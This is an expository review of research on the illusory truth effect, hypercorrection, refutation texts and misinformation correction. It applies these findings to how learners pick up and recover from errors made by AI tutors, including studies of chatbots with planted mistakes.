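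Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished. After correcting for this, they estimated an effect size of 0.37. If ratings follow a bell curve, an average repeated statement seems truer than about 64% of new ones. The effect varied a good deal between studies.

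Researchers disagree about the cause. According to *Illusory implications*, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed that people at first believe any idea they entertain and must then "unbelieve" it. Others think that people take ease of processing as a sign of truth, and a statement is easier to process the second time. This habit is reasonable when most of what people hear repeatedly is correct. It would also help explain why knowledge offers so little protection, since someone who finds a sentence easy to read may see no need to search their memory for a contradiction. Ye and colleagues note that the effect occurs even when people have the relevant knowledge, although it is unreliable for extremely implausible statements.

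The meta-analysis also supports what Marsh and Fazio found about warnings. The effect was 0.34 in studies that warned people before they first read the statements and 0.44 in studies that did not, a difference that was not significant once the researchers accounted for other features of the studies. Asking people to judge each statement as they first read it reduced the effect much more, to 0.10, compared with 0.47 for people who simply read. This protection may be brief, since Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which it wore off after about two days.

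An AI tutor may state a wrong idea in an explanation, use it again in a worked example and repeat it in a summary. Rewording the idea does not seem to weaken the effect of repetition, which was at least as large when the second statement kept only the gist of the first. However, only 16 of the 366 estimates came from such comparisons.

### A false answer after a right one, and after a wrong one

The errors in the stories are part of a plot, but a tutor usually answers a question directly. Metcalfe and Eich came closer to this situation in *Memory and truth* (2019). Columbia University students typed answers to general knowledge questions and rated their confidence. After each answer, the computer displayed a word in red for two seconds, and the students had to learn it. Sometimes it was the correct answer, and sometimes it was a plausible false one. On a final test shortly afterwards, the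 researchers asked for the factually correct answers.

In three of the five experiments, the truth of the red word did not depend on whether the student had been right. The table gives the share of correct answers on the final test.

| Student's first answer | Red word | 24 students, not told which words were true | 40 students, not told | 24 students, told the truth at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
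| Right | True | 99% | 95% | 97% |
| Right | False | 69% | 87% | 99% |
| Wrong | True | 56% | 42% | 63% |
| Wrong | False | 2% | 3% | 55% |

Students who began with the right answer lost 30 percentage points in one experiment and 8 in the other when the computer gave them a false word. Most still returned to the right answer, especially if they had been confident in it. Knowledge protected these students better than it protected the readers of the stories. They had produced their own answer moments earlier, so the conflict with the red word was easy to notice, and the instructions had told them the word might differ from their answer.

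Students who began with a wrong answer had no such protection. In the experiment with 40 students, they remembered 54% of the false words and 53% of the true ones. On the final test they were almost never right after a false word, compared with 42% or 56% of the time after a true one. These students did not know the right answer to begin with, so much of that gap comes from their failure to learn it. An evaluator who counts only the beliefs that a tutor damages would miss this lost learning.

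The results in the right-hand column are more encouraging. When the computer immediately told students which words were false and gave the true answer, false words did not hurt students who had started with the right answer. Students who had started with a wrong answer did nearly as well after a false word as after a true one. In practice, though, few learners receive a correction seconds after the error.

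### Corrections that fade within a week

In experiments on the hypercorrection effect, feedback most often corrects the errors people are surest of, though common sense suggests these should be the hardest to correct. Metcalfe and Eich list studies that found this effect in children and young adults, and to a lesser extent in older adults, with classroom materials as well as trivia.

In *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return* (2011), Butler, Fazio and Marsh tested whether such corrections last. They gave 50 Duke University undergraduates 120 questions about basic science, such as what a camel stores in its hump. The students rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 7 and then saw the correct answer for six seconds. Half answered the same questions again after six minutes, and the other half after a week.

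Students corrected 86% of their errors after six minutes but only 56% after a week. At both times, they were more likely to correct errors they had made with confidence, which is known as the hypercorrection effect. But when students had forgotten the correct answer after a week, they were more likely to repeat their original mistake if they had been confident in it.

The two findings seem to conflict, but they concern different sets of errors. Suppose that students make 100 confident errors and 100 hesitant ones. These numbers are invented, apart from the overall correction rate of 56%:

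| | Confident errors | Hesitant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Made at first | 100 | 100 |
| Corrected after a week | 65 | 47 |
| Not corrected | 35 | 53 |
| Same mistake repeated | 14 | 17 |
| Repeated, as a share of those not corrected | 40% | 32% |

Students fix more of the confident errors, but they also repeat a larger share of those they fail to fix. In this example they still repeat fewer confident errors in total, because fewer remain.

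Butler and colleagues found only a weak tendency for students to repeat their more confident errors. The gamma correlation between confidence and repetition was .15, on a scale from −1 to 1. At that value, if a student made two errors with different levels of confidence and repeated only one, the repeated error would be the more confident one 57.5% of the time.

Students corrected 56% of the errors. The other 44% include blanks and new mistakes as well as old errors that had come back.

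### Storage strength and retrieval strength

The psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork distinguish two kinds of memory strength. Storage strength is how thoroughly a person has learned something. It builds up with use and hardly declines. Retrieval strength is how easily the person can recall it at a given moment. It falls when the person does not use the memory, and it falls faster when storage strength is low.

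A student may have believed since childhood that camels store water in their humps, so this belief has high storage strength. When the student learns that the hump contains fat, the surprise makes the new answer memorable, and a few minutes later it comes to mind first. But the student has met it only once, so its storage strength is low. If nobody mentions camels for a week, "fat" becomes hard to recall, and "water" comes to mind again.

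The same student has no idea which place on Earth is the driest and guesses the Gobi Desert. The correct answer causes little surprise, and the student is more likely to forget it. But the student didn't already believe it was the Gobi, so a week later they may well guess something else.

On this account, confidence makes the correction more memorable, but it is also a sign that the old error is well established. *Understanding the Hypercorrection Effect* (Fazio, 2010) provides some evidence that surprise plays a part. People remembered the source of the feedback better after confident errors and after hesitant answers that turned out to be right. In both cases, the feedback differed from what they expected.

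How long a tutor's error lasts should then depend largely on which idea the learner acquired first. A learner who knew the right answer for years and picks up a false one from a single conversation may drift back to the right answer without help, but a learner new to the topic has no older idea to return to. Over-validation would be the worst case, because the tutor strengthens a false idea the learner already has, and a single later correction would have to compete with it. These are predictions from the theory, and none of the experiments described here followed a tutor's errors in this way.

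### Whether practice keeps the old error away

In the last of the five experiments in her dissertation, Fazio found that confident errors stayed corrected a week later. This seems to contradict the 2011 study, which she co-authored, probably because the researchers followed different errors. Fazio's finding concerns errors that people had already corrected after feedback. Identifying those errors required a test, which also gave people practice in recalling the right answers. In the 2011 study, the students who came back after a week had only seen the correct answers.

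In Duke Today's *New Insights Into How to Correct False Knowledge*, Butler similarly says that one presentation of feedback is not enough for a lasting correction, and he recommends that students practise recalling the right answer. The 2011 study did not test this remedy, but Janet Metcalfe and David Miele did in 2014, and they reported that an earlier test prevented the errors from returning.

*Combatting rumors around the French election*, a later study of fact-checking, suggests that the benefit of taking a test after reading may be modest for longer texts. People read articles that corrected political rumours. A week later, their accuracy was about 11 percentage points lower on the main idea and 18 points lower on details. People who had taken a test straight after reading did about 11 points better on details than people who had not. They also did about 7 points better on the main idea,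 but that difference could have been due to chance. These results measure memory for the articles, so they do not show how many readers went back to believing the rumours.

Arranging the practice is difficult because someone must first know about the error, and a teacher seldom knows which students an AI tutor has misled.

### From trivia to explanations

In almost all of these experiments, the answer is a name, a number or a word. A student can replace "water" with "fat" without changing anything else they believe. The idea of stored force is harder to replace, so the 56% may be too optimistic for a wrong causal explanation. But six seconds with the right answer is very little correction. A teacher would normally give a reason, and a text that explains why the old idea is wrong may work considerably better.

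Most of the participants were undergraduates at selective American universities, who are practised at learning from text, but some of the findings extend to other groups. The work on exam questions included high school students, and Marsh, Balota and Roediger found in *Learning facts from fiction* that healthy older adults also picked up false facts from stories. Younger children could be more vulnerable because they know less, though hypercorrection occurs in children too.

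The experiments with planted facts and corrected errors also stop after about a week, while a school course lasts for months. Some studies of illusory truth used longer delays, and across these the effect size was 0.25, not significantly different from the effect on the same day. That suggests a slow decline, but a slightly higher truth rating is a much weaker outcome than a false belief that a student uses in an exam.

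The experiments are least informative about the confident tone of AI tutors, because Butler and colleagues did not vary how sure the feedback sounded. But Metcalfe and Eich cite a 2017 experiment by Rich and colleagues in which error correction depended on whether people believed the feedback. If a confident tone makes feedback more believable, it should help tutors correct misconceptions but also make learners more likely to pick up new ones from a tutor's errors.

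In the meta-analysis of illusory truth, people rated statements as less true than new ones if researchers had earlier attached a phrase such as "it is unlikely that" (effect size −0.57). This result rests on only seven estimates, and "it is unlikely that" means a statement is probably false, which is stronger than admitting doubt. Marking statements as true raised the illusory truth effect from 0.43 to 0.70, although this difference disappeared under one set of assumptions about missing data. These results don't show whether learners would be safer with a tutor that said "I think, but I'm not certain." Finding out would require giving two groups the same wrong explanation, one in an assured voice and the other in a hesitant one, and testing both some weeks later.

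## Refutation texts and what it takes to undo a misconception

The students in Butler and colleagues' experiment saw each correct answer for six seconds, and nobody told them why their own answer was wrong. A refutation text gives a fuller correction. The writer states a misconception, says it is wrong and explains the correct idea. Here is a three-sentence example about the seasons, beside a plain explanation.

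| Plain explanation | Refutation text |
|---|---|
| The Earth's axis has a tilt of about 23 degrees. As the Earth goes round the Sun, first one hemisphere and then the other leans towards it. The hemisphere that leans towards the Sun has summer, because sunlight strikes it more directly and for more hours each day. | Many people think that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun. This is wrong, because the Earth is closest in early January, in the middle of the northern winter. The hemisphere that leans towards the Sun has summer, because sunlight strikes it more directly and for more hours each day. |

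Both versions are accurate, and their last sentences are identical. But a student who believes the distance theory can read the plain version without noticing that it conflicts with that belief, and may take "leans towards the Sun" to mean that one hemisphere gets closer and therefore warmer.

Some misconceptions can be refuted without a causal explanation. Schroeder and Kucera (2022), in *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning*, give the example of the peregrine falcon, which many people believe is still on the American list of endangered species. The writer only has to add that the last subspecies came off the list in 1999. Refuting a wrong explanation takes more work. According to Yazbec, Borovsky and Kaschak (2019), in *Examining the impact of text style and epistemic beliefs on conceptual change*, a good refutation text explicitly rejects the old idea, explicitly endorses the new one and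 gives enough support for it, such as a causal explanation.

### How a refutation is supposed to work

The usual account of how people revise misconceptions is the Knowledge Revision Components framework, which Panayiota Kendeou and Edward O'Brien published in 2014. They assume that people never delete anything from long-term memory, which fits Shtulman's evidence that old intuitions survive beside correct science. On that assumption, a correction can succeed only by making the right idea come to mind more readily than the wrong one. *KReC-MD* (Butterfuss and Kendeou, 2021) therefore defines knowledge revision as a gradual fall in the activation of the misconception.

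In the seasons example, the first sentence brings the distance theory to mind, because reading automatically reactivates related memories. The reader reaches the second sentence with that theory still in working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, and so can notice that the two ideas conflict. The third sentence supplies a new cause to replace the old one. The new cause also connects with things the reader already knows, such as long summer evenings and a high midday Sun, which makes it easier to recall. The next time someone asks about summer, the two ideas compete, and the reader has a better chance of recalling the tilt.

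The plain explanation leaves out the first step, so the old idea may stay dormant. Similarly, some readers who knew that Edison invented the light bulb did not use that knowledge when a story credited Franklin.

In *Knowledge revision through the lenses of the three-pronged approach*, Kendeou, Butterfuss and colleagues (2019) looked for these steps by asking people to think aloud as they read refutation texts and by timing their reading. They found signs that readers had both ideas active at once and integrated the new one with what they knew.

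### What refutation adds to a correct explanation

Schroeder and Kucera combined 44 comparisons covering 3,869 people, most of them university students, and found an effect size of 0.41 in favour of refutation texts. If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of a refutation text did better than about 66% of the comparison group.

That comparison group had also received the correct information. Schroeder and Kucera left out studies in which the other group read nothing or read about something else. In 30 of the comparisons, the other group read an ordinary factual text on the same content. In ten they read an unspecified kind of text, in three they solved problems, and one study used a mixture. The 0.41 therefore measures what refutation adds to a correct explanation, and the total effect of correcting someone should be larger.

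When a study tested people more than once, Schroeder and Kucera used the latest test. Seventeen of the tests took place on the day of reading, 11 between two days and a week later, 13 between eight days and a month later, and two after more than a month. One study gave no date. The advantage of refutation texts did not shrink with time. It was 0.39 on the same day and 0.43 between eight days and a month later.

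Studies with disappointing results often go unpublished, which would make these averages too high. Schroeder and Kucera found no significant sign that small, unfavourable studies were missing. They also used trim and fill, a method that adds hypothetical studies until the results are symmetrical around the average. It added ten studies and lowered the estimate to 0.28. They concluded that publication bias was not a substantial concern, but their figures give some reason for doubt. The effect averaged 0.45 in journal articles and only 0.11 in dissertations, which students usually have to finish whatever they find.

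In *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*, Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024) searched harder for unpublished work, and a quarter of their 71 articles were unpublished. With data from 10,265 people, they estimated that refutation texts had an advantage of 0.37 over other texts on the same content. The effect was slightly smaller in unpublished studies than in published ones (0.31 against 0.39), but the difference could be due to chance. Together, the two meta-analyses seem to support an advantage of between 0.3 and 0.4.

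Refutation texts do not seem to do better merely because they are longer or better written. Danielson and colleagues tested 26 features of the studies, including the length and cohesion of the texts, the age of the readers and the delay before the test, and none made a significant difference. Schroeder and Kucera found an advantage of 0.45 even where the refutation and plain texts differed in length by less than 10%. Most trials begin with a pretest, which could itself bring the misconception to mind. Danielson and colleagues cite an experiment in which only some participants took a pretest. The pretest helped, but refutation texts still did better than plain ones.

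Refutation texts apparently work much better in some studies than in others, although Danielson and colleagues conclude that the texts work consistently, with little variation. The 95% prediction interval they report, the range where the true effect in a new study should usually fall, runs from −0.53 to 1.26. None of the 26 features explains why the effect varies so much.

Danielson and colleagues found no evidence of a widespread problem with students picking up a misconception because a text named it, though teachers sometimes worry about this. Only five of Schroeder and Kucera's 44 comparisons favoured the alternative to refutation text.

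### The same readers two weeks later

Corrected misconceptions can return even when refutation texts keep their advantage over plain texts. Mason and Geller (2025), in *Overcoming Science Misconceptions*, asked 95 undergraduates to judge six common science misconceptions true or false, mixed with true statements. Each student then read refutation texts on three of the misconceptions and plain texts on the other three. The two versions of each text were 250 to 450 words long and nearly identical, but only the refutation version had a statement in its first paragraph rejecting the misconception. The students judged the statements again immediately after reading and two weeks later. The table gives the share of misconceptions they judged true.

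| | Before reading | Straight afterwards | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutation text | 61% | 21% | 29% |
| Plain text | 66% | 40% | 45% |

The refutation texts' lead fell only from 19 percentage points to 16, but some of the misconceptions came back. After two weeks, students accepted 29% of the false statements they had read a full refutation of, nearly half the original share. Acceptance rose less after plain texts, and that rise could be due to chance. Schroeder and Kucera may have seen no decline because an effect size compares two groups at one moment, so it can stay level while misconceptions return in both.

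Belief in the misconceptions also fell with plain texts, by 21 points over the two weeks, compared with 32 points with refutations. The experiment had no group that read nothing, so part of both drops may come from taking the test again.

Students were more likely to give up a misconception if they found the text surprising, and this was still true two weeks later. How confusing they found the text did not predict whether they changed their minds. Surprise accounted for part of the refutation texts' advantage, which is consistent with the idea that surprise leads people to correct confident errors more often than less confident ones.

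Studies that tested readers after other delays had mixed results. Danielson and colleagues cite one in which the advantage of refutation texts lasted six months and another, on myths about autism, in which it faded even among knowledgeable readers.

### Whole lessons instead of a page

Danielson and colleagues note that most researchers in the field expect deeply rooted concepts to need longer and more interactive teaching than a few minutes of reading. Kendeou and O'Brien's framework has a similar limit, since Butterfuss and Kendeou define a misconception as a single belief, which is closest to Chi's simplest type. A student who thinks of force as a substance has a larger problem than one false belief.

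Pacaci and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of conceptual change strategies in science education*, combined 218 studies of three teaching strategies, with 18,051 students, and found an average effect size of 1.10. In cognitive conflict, teachers confront students with evidence that their idea fails, as Posner and colleagues recommended. In cognitive bridging, which is closer to diSessa's advice, they start from something students already understand correctly and lead them to the new idea. In an ontological category shift, they teach the category that Chi thinks students lack, for example by presenting heat as a process.

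We can't conclude that these strategies are nearly three times as effective as a refutation text, because they usually take up whole lessons and the comparison group in classroom research often gets ordinary teaching rather than a closely matched version of the same material. An average effect above 1 is also remarkably high for education. Given diSessa's remark that almost every published method works, some failures may have gone unreported.

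### Why research on misinformation is gloomier

Psychologists who study misinformation are much less optimistic about correction. Their best-known finding is the continued influence effect, in which people keep using a false claim in their reasoning after learning that it is false. Johnson and Seifert (1994) had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Most people remembered the correction, but many still brought up the paint and gas when they had to explain details such as the thick smoke. They did so less often if the later reports also gave another cause, such as arson.

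Kendeou and O'Brien's framework explains this quite well. Learning that the closet was empty rules out one explanation for the fire but doesn't supply another to compete with it. The evidence of arson does supply one, as the tilt does in the seasons example.

In *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (2023), Chan and Albarracín combined 205 effect sizes from studies with about 61,000 people. The misinformation studied included the rumour that Covid vaccines contain microchips. The average effect of a correction was only 0.19, with a margin of error from −0.06 to 0.43, so they could not be confident that corrections worked on average.

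The difference between the two fields is larger than 0.19 and 0.41 suggest. In refutation trials, which produced the 0.41, both groups receive the correct explanation, so the effect size measures only what the refutation adds. Misinformation researchers more often compare a correction with no correction, which should produce a larger effect.

The topics explain part of the difference. Someone who rejects vaccines may distrust the people who correct them and have friends who share the belief, while few students care whether the seasons depend on tilt or distance. Chan and Albarracín found that corrections worked less well on health and on politically polarised issues. Danielson and colleagues found no significant difference between controversial topics (0.46) and other topics (0.39), but their test was crude because they counted topics as broad as zoology and cognitive psychology as controversial.

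The corrections also differ in detail. A fact-checker may add one line or a warning label, while Mason and Geller's students read at least 250 words that included a scientific explanation. Chan and Albarracín found that more detailed corrections worked better.

Finally, the two fields often measure different outcomes. Schroeder and Kucera included only tests of factual learning, not measures of belief or opinion. A student can correctly report what scientists think without agreeing with them. The questions about the warehouse fire were more demanding because people had to reason about the event, and they could still rely on the old claim when they did.

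Like the report about the closet, a tutor's error may be the only explanation the learner has, so just telling the learner it was wrong will probably not be enough. But most school subjects are uncontroversial and have a correct explanation to replace the error. If someone provides it, the results should be closer to those of the refutation trials.

### What a repair costs

A student can read a refutation text in about two minutes, but most of the effort of correcting a misconception goes into finding out what to refute.

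The researchers in these trials chose common misconceptions in advance, so they had a good idea of what their readers believed. *The Refutation Text (RT) as a bridge for scientific conceptual change* (Amiruddin, Winarno and colleagues, 2026) suggests that students engage more deeply when the misconception in the text matches their own. Refuting a similar but different misconception can leave the student's error in place. For example, a student who thinks the tilt warms one hemisphere by bringing it nearer the Sun can accept that the Earth is closest to the Sun in January and still keep that belief. That student needs a refutation that explains how little the tilt alters the distance.

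The trials offer less support than expected for matching a refutation to the reader's misconception. Danielson and colleagues predicted that refutation texts would work better in studies that excluded readers who already had accurate beliefs, but the effect was about the same (0.36 against 0.38). However, excluding those readers shows only that the rest were wrong, not which misconception each one had. Better evidence comes from classrooms, where students learned more on topics with strongly held misconceptions if their teacher knew the popular wrong answer as well as the right one.

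Many people can share the work of diagnosing a common misconception. One person writes the refutation, and teachers can use it with every class without knowing which students need it, since it seldom harms the others.

An error that an AI tutor makes in a private conversation may go unnoticed. The learner thinks the explanation is correct, and the teacher was not there. The developer may have a record of the conversation, but the mistake looks like any other reply unless someone checks it. Even then, the record may not show whether the learner believed it. The same tutor may explain the concept correctly a week later, but probably with a plain explanation that doesn't address the earlier mistake, because nobody has identified it.

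Ordinary teaching will still correct some of these errors without addressing them directly. Students believed their misconceptions less after reading Mason and Geller's plain texts, even though the texts never mentioned those misconceptions. If a pupil's class studies the seasons next month, the textbook may correct the pupil's error in the same way. But an adult who studies alone and moves on to another subject may never see the correct explanation.

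Teachers can also look for errors they do not know about by asking students to explain an idea in their own words. If a true/false question asks whether the Earth's tilt causes the seasons, a student who understands the mechanism and one who thinks the tilt brings a hemisphere closer to the Sun will both answer "true". In *Investigating epistemic emotions experienced while reading refutation texts*, people who had read refutation texts wrote better explanations than those who had read plain texts, but the two groups did not differ significantly on true/false questions. Written explanations take time to mark, though, so a teacher with 30 students cannot collect them for every concept that a tutor might have explained wrongly.

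If a tutor repeats a common misconception, someone has probably already written a refutation, but everyday experience may make the idea hard to dislodge. An unusual error is harder to find but may be easier to correct once found.

### Taught ideas and everyday ones

The second half of that trade-off assumes that ideas from instruction are easier to undo than ideas from everyday experience. Kendeou and O'Brien's framework, like diSessa's account, gives some reason to think so. Everyday experience keeps reactivating the distance theory but not a tutor's claim that the Sun shines more brightly in summer, so the correct explanation should compete more easily with the tutor's claim. But the people who read about the warehouse fire also had no experience to support the story of the paint and gas. They had learned it minutes earlier, and it still influenced their reasoning after the correction.

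P-values are a useful case because few people encounter them outside a course or a research paper. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there is no real effect, but many people misread it as the probability that there is no real effect. Haller and Krauss reported in 2002 that 80% of the methodology instructors they tested at German universities accepted at least one false statement of this kind, so students could easily learn such errors from their teachers.

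In *An extended refutation text and funny videos reduce notorious p-value misconceptions*, one group read a refutation text of about 400 words, twice the usual length, while the control group read about e-learning. The refutation reduced the misconceptions, so a short text can reduce at least some misconceptions that people pick up through instruction. The result cannot show that these are easier to correct than everyday misconceptions. The effect also cannot be compared with the 0.41 from Schroeder and Kucera, because the control group received no correct explanation.

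The misreading of p-values also comes only partly from teaching. Researchers want to know how likely their hypothesis is to be true, and the wrong definition makes the p-value look like the answer.

How long someone has held a misconception may matter more than where it came from. By the time a teacher corrects an everyday misconception, the student has usually relied on it for years, whereas an error learned from a tutor might be only a day old. But a psychologist who learned the wrong definition of a p-value as a first-year student and has used it in every paper since has had as much practice with it as most people have with the idea that the seasons are caused by Earth's changing distance from the sun.

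## A statistics chatbot with planted errors

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make errors. Unlike the experiments described so far, theirs had learners use an AI tutor that made mistakes. Because they planted the errors, their results depend on how learners react to a mistake, not on how often a particular model makes one.

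Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) describes how 177 college students and other adult learners worked through practice problems in an environment like the online course platform Coursera. They consulted the chatbot as they saw fit. Some of its answers contained a specific factual error that the researchers had designed for the topic.

In an invented example, the chatbot tells a learner that doubling a sample halves the standard error, which measures how far a sample's average tends to fall from the true average. The standard error is actually the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size. If the standard deviation is 20, a sample of 100 people has a standard error of 2, a sample of 200 has one of about 1.4, and reaching 1 takes 400 people. But the false rule sounds reasonable, and a beginner could apply it to every problem about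 sample size.

The conditions made it fairly easy to catch mistakes. Participants had an online textbook, a search engine, and a button under every answer for reporting problems. The researchers told them to use the button and paid a small bonus for reports. Even so, learners had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right on average, compared with 60% to 66% on the same problems for those who did not.

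Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors lowered self-efficacy, a learner's belief that they can do the work. But with the physics videos, students who had learned the wrong idea of force felt they understood it about as well as the others did. Perhaps learners sense that something is wrong when they solve problems with a wrong rule, but not when they watch a video.

The study was a quasi-experiment, meaning that assignment to groups was not fully random, so the groups may have differed from the start. The researchers therefore used Bayesian causal inference to estimate the effect of the errors themselves. Initial differences would have to be very large to produce a gap of 30 points or more alone.

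In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) report a similar result from a randomised trial of 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones brought no significant improvement over no explanation. Li and colleagues' figures cannot show whether correct explanations also failed to help in statistics, because they compare learners who met errors with learners who did not, and neither group used the textbook alone.

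### Why learners did not check

Many participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with something they already knew. This is sensible for an expert, but a beginner may know nothing that conflicts with a wrong answer. The habit is worse for someone with a misconception, who will see no conflict when the chatbot makes the same mistake and may see one when the chatbot is right.

Others assumed that the chatbot knew better, especially if they were new to the topic. Li blames the chatbot's eloquent, confident style. Participants who trusted it less did report errors correctly more often. Their distrust may have made them check, but they may also have known more statistics to begin with.

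In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), 63 university students described how they spot AI errors. Some relied on intuition. Others compared the answer with another source or asked the model again. Asking again is a weak check, since a model that has learned a popular misconception may well repeat it. Surveys like this also miss the errors that students didn't notice.

*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), an evaluation of AI feedback on statistics exams, distinguishes errors that students can easily spot from wrong explanations that are convincingly worded. It assumes that the convincing ones do more harm in the long term, but does not measure this. A student who recognises an error and works out the right answer could even learn from it.

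### Who lost most

People who had used chatbots less and non-native English speakers were less likely to report errors. Accuracy fell most among women and among participants who knew less about the subject beforehand.

The result for prior knowledge fits Metcalfe and Eich's experiments, in which a false answer did the most damage to students who had started with a wrong answer. Stevens News does not explain the difference between women and men. The subgroup estimates are also less certain than the overall result because each uses only part of the sample of 177.

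Li suggests that instructors might keep such chatbots away from students who are meeting a concept for the first time and introduce them later, for example when the class is preparing for a test. But a student who already understands the basics has less need of a tutor. The advice makes most sense where a teacher can give the first explanation, but a chatbot may be the only tutor available to someone learning alone.

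### How many errors went unnoticed

Learners may have noticed more than the 15% of errors they reported. To report an error, a learner has to notice it, bother to press the button and identify the problem correctly. Someone with a vague suspicion might just look in the textbook and carry on.

Outside an experiment, students sometimes correct the chatbot directly. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) includes a conversation in which ChatGPT gave the mean of some scores as 11. The student asked whether the answer should be 12.167, ChatGPT apologised, and the student moved on to the next question. A count of formal reports would not have included this correction. The error was also easy to catch because the student already had the right number.

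The practice scores allow a rough estimate of how many learners believed the planted errors. The midpoints of the two score ranges are 27.5% for learners shown the errors and 63% for the comparison group. If learners who did not believe an error did as well as the comparison group, and those who believed it always answered wrongly, then about 56% believed the error and 44% (27.5 ÷ 63) did not. That 44% is nearly three times the report rate.

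Both assumptions are crude. If some misled learners got a problem right by luck, fewer than 44% avoided being misled. Some of those may have ignored the chatbot without noticing its error, so the detection rate was probably between 15% and 44%. More than half of the errors still seem to have misled learners, even though they had a textbook open and money to gain from checking.

### After the AI is switched off

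The accuracy figures come from practice problems that learners did with access to the chatbot. Neither the abstract nor Stevens News mentions a later test without it. The study therefore shows immediate harm but doesn't establish that it lasts. After applying a wrong rule to two problems, a learner could forget it by the evening or remember it better because they had used it.

In two studies of other tasks, researchers took the AI away and tested people again in the same session. In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) asked 160 people to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants classified six buildings alone, then 12 with one of four kinds of support, then six more alone. One group got the AI's classification with a correct explanation. Another got the classification with an explanation that did not fit it, such as strong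 vertical lines and geometric forms for a building classified as Georgian.

On the last six buildings, people who had seen correct explanations scored 72.5% and people who had seen incorrect ones scored 63.3%. Those who had seen only the AI's classifications scored 65.4%, and those with no AI scored 51.3%. Spitzer and colleagues call the gap between correct and incorrect explanations a misinformation effect, but the evidence for it is weak. The p-value was 0.085, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the group with correct explanations had also done better before it saw any. From the first test to the last, the group with correct explanations improved by 13.7 percentage points and the group with incorrect ones by 11.2.

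People apparently learned the styles from the classifications and got little from the explanations, good or bad. The wrong explanations did more damage when participants had to describe each style in their own words. An AI grader gave an average score of 54.6% to people who had seen the wrong explanations and 62.4% to people who had seen only classifications. A student whose tutor gives right answers for wrong reasons could also pass a multiple-choice test but fail to explain the subject.

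The outcome is different when the AI's answers are wrong. In the first of three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had 175 students diagnose an imaginary disease from pictures of dark and light cells. The correct diagnosis depended only on which colour was in the majority. A simulated AI gave advice on the first 60 pictures. Its advice was always wrong when 40% of the cells were dark and 60% were light, and right for all the other pictures.

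The researchers then switched the AI off. Students who had received no information about its accuracy still misclassified 19% of the 40/60 pictures, but only 3% of the mirror-image pictures, with 60% dark cells, where the AI had always been right. They had all passed a practice round before the AI appeared, so they knew the rule. They also knew that the AI was fallible, since they later estimated its error rate at 22% (it was about 17%), but they still picked up its mistakes.

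### Warnings and expressions of doubt

Vicente and Matute told one group at the start that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. While the AI was on, this group misclassified 13% of the 40/60 pictures, compared with 29% for those who weren't told. After the AI was turned off, the figures were 7% and 19%, but that difference was not significant. In the second experiment, a general message about possible errors and biases reduced the mistakes people carried over. In the third, people who never had AI advice made fewer errors than people who had both the advice and the warning.

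A warning helped readers much less in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, by Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025). In the first experiment, most of the 603 American participants read a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, which the researchers had produced with ChatGPT. Some first saw ChatGPT's own notice that it can make mistakes, but the article influenced their reasoning about as much as it did without the notice. Others first read a longer passage on why AI systems get things wrong. This made them trust AI less in general but did not significantly weaken the article's effect. In a second experiment, correcting the article's specific claims reduced its influence, and combining the correction with the passage removed that influence entirely.

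The difference is probably how easy it was to check. Vicente and Matute's students could look at the picture and see which colour was more common. Spearing and colleagues' readers would have needed to know some economics, just as a beginner in statistics needs to know some statistics. A general warning gives people a reason to check but doesn't give them that knowledge. Marsh and Fazio's warnings to readers of error-filled stories failed in much the same way.

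In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief tested a warning in real lessons. The 252 pupils in their analysis, aged 12 and 13, attended a school in Tokyo and practised solving pairs of linear equations with software featuring a cartoon fox called Maddox. Some pupils saw a pop-up warning that Maddox could make mistakes, with a request to think critically about its guidance. The rest saw a pop-up with only a request to read Maddox's messages carefully.

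Pupils who got the warning asked for an average of 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 in the other group. The two groups made about the same number of errors and took about the same amount of time. Whether the warned pupils learned more is unknown, because class cancellations kept many pupils from taking the final test and the researchers did not report the scores.

Pupils may have asked for extra hints because they were thinking harder about the guidance, or because they felt less sure of themselves. The extra hints also came from Maddox, so asking for one was not an independent check. The experiment also could not show whether the warning helped anyone catch a mistake, because the researchers had written the hints in advance and none contained an error. Nagashima and colleagues note that errors do not always harm learning. They cite, among other work, a study of mathematics tutoring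 which suggests that even very inaccurate feedback can support learning gains under certain conditions.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, changed the chatbot's answers instead of adding a notice. Learners who used a version with shorter answers were better at detecting errors that involved a logical fallacy, but they did not consult other resources more often. This fits the idea that shorter answers make the reasoning easier to follow. A learner who doesn't know the subject can still notice that a conclusion does not follow from what came before, but shortening an answer does not make a false formula easier to spot.

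Another version expressed uncertainty in every answer. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong responses, but the effects on their learning were mixed. Constant doubt probably hinders learning somewhat, because it applies to right answers as well as wrong ones. A learner who turns away from the chatbot also has to find the correct explanation elsewhere, and Li and colleagues conclude that designers need to keep such learners engaged in the work.

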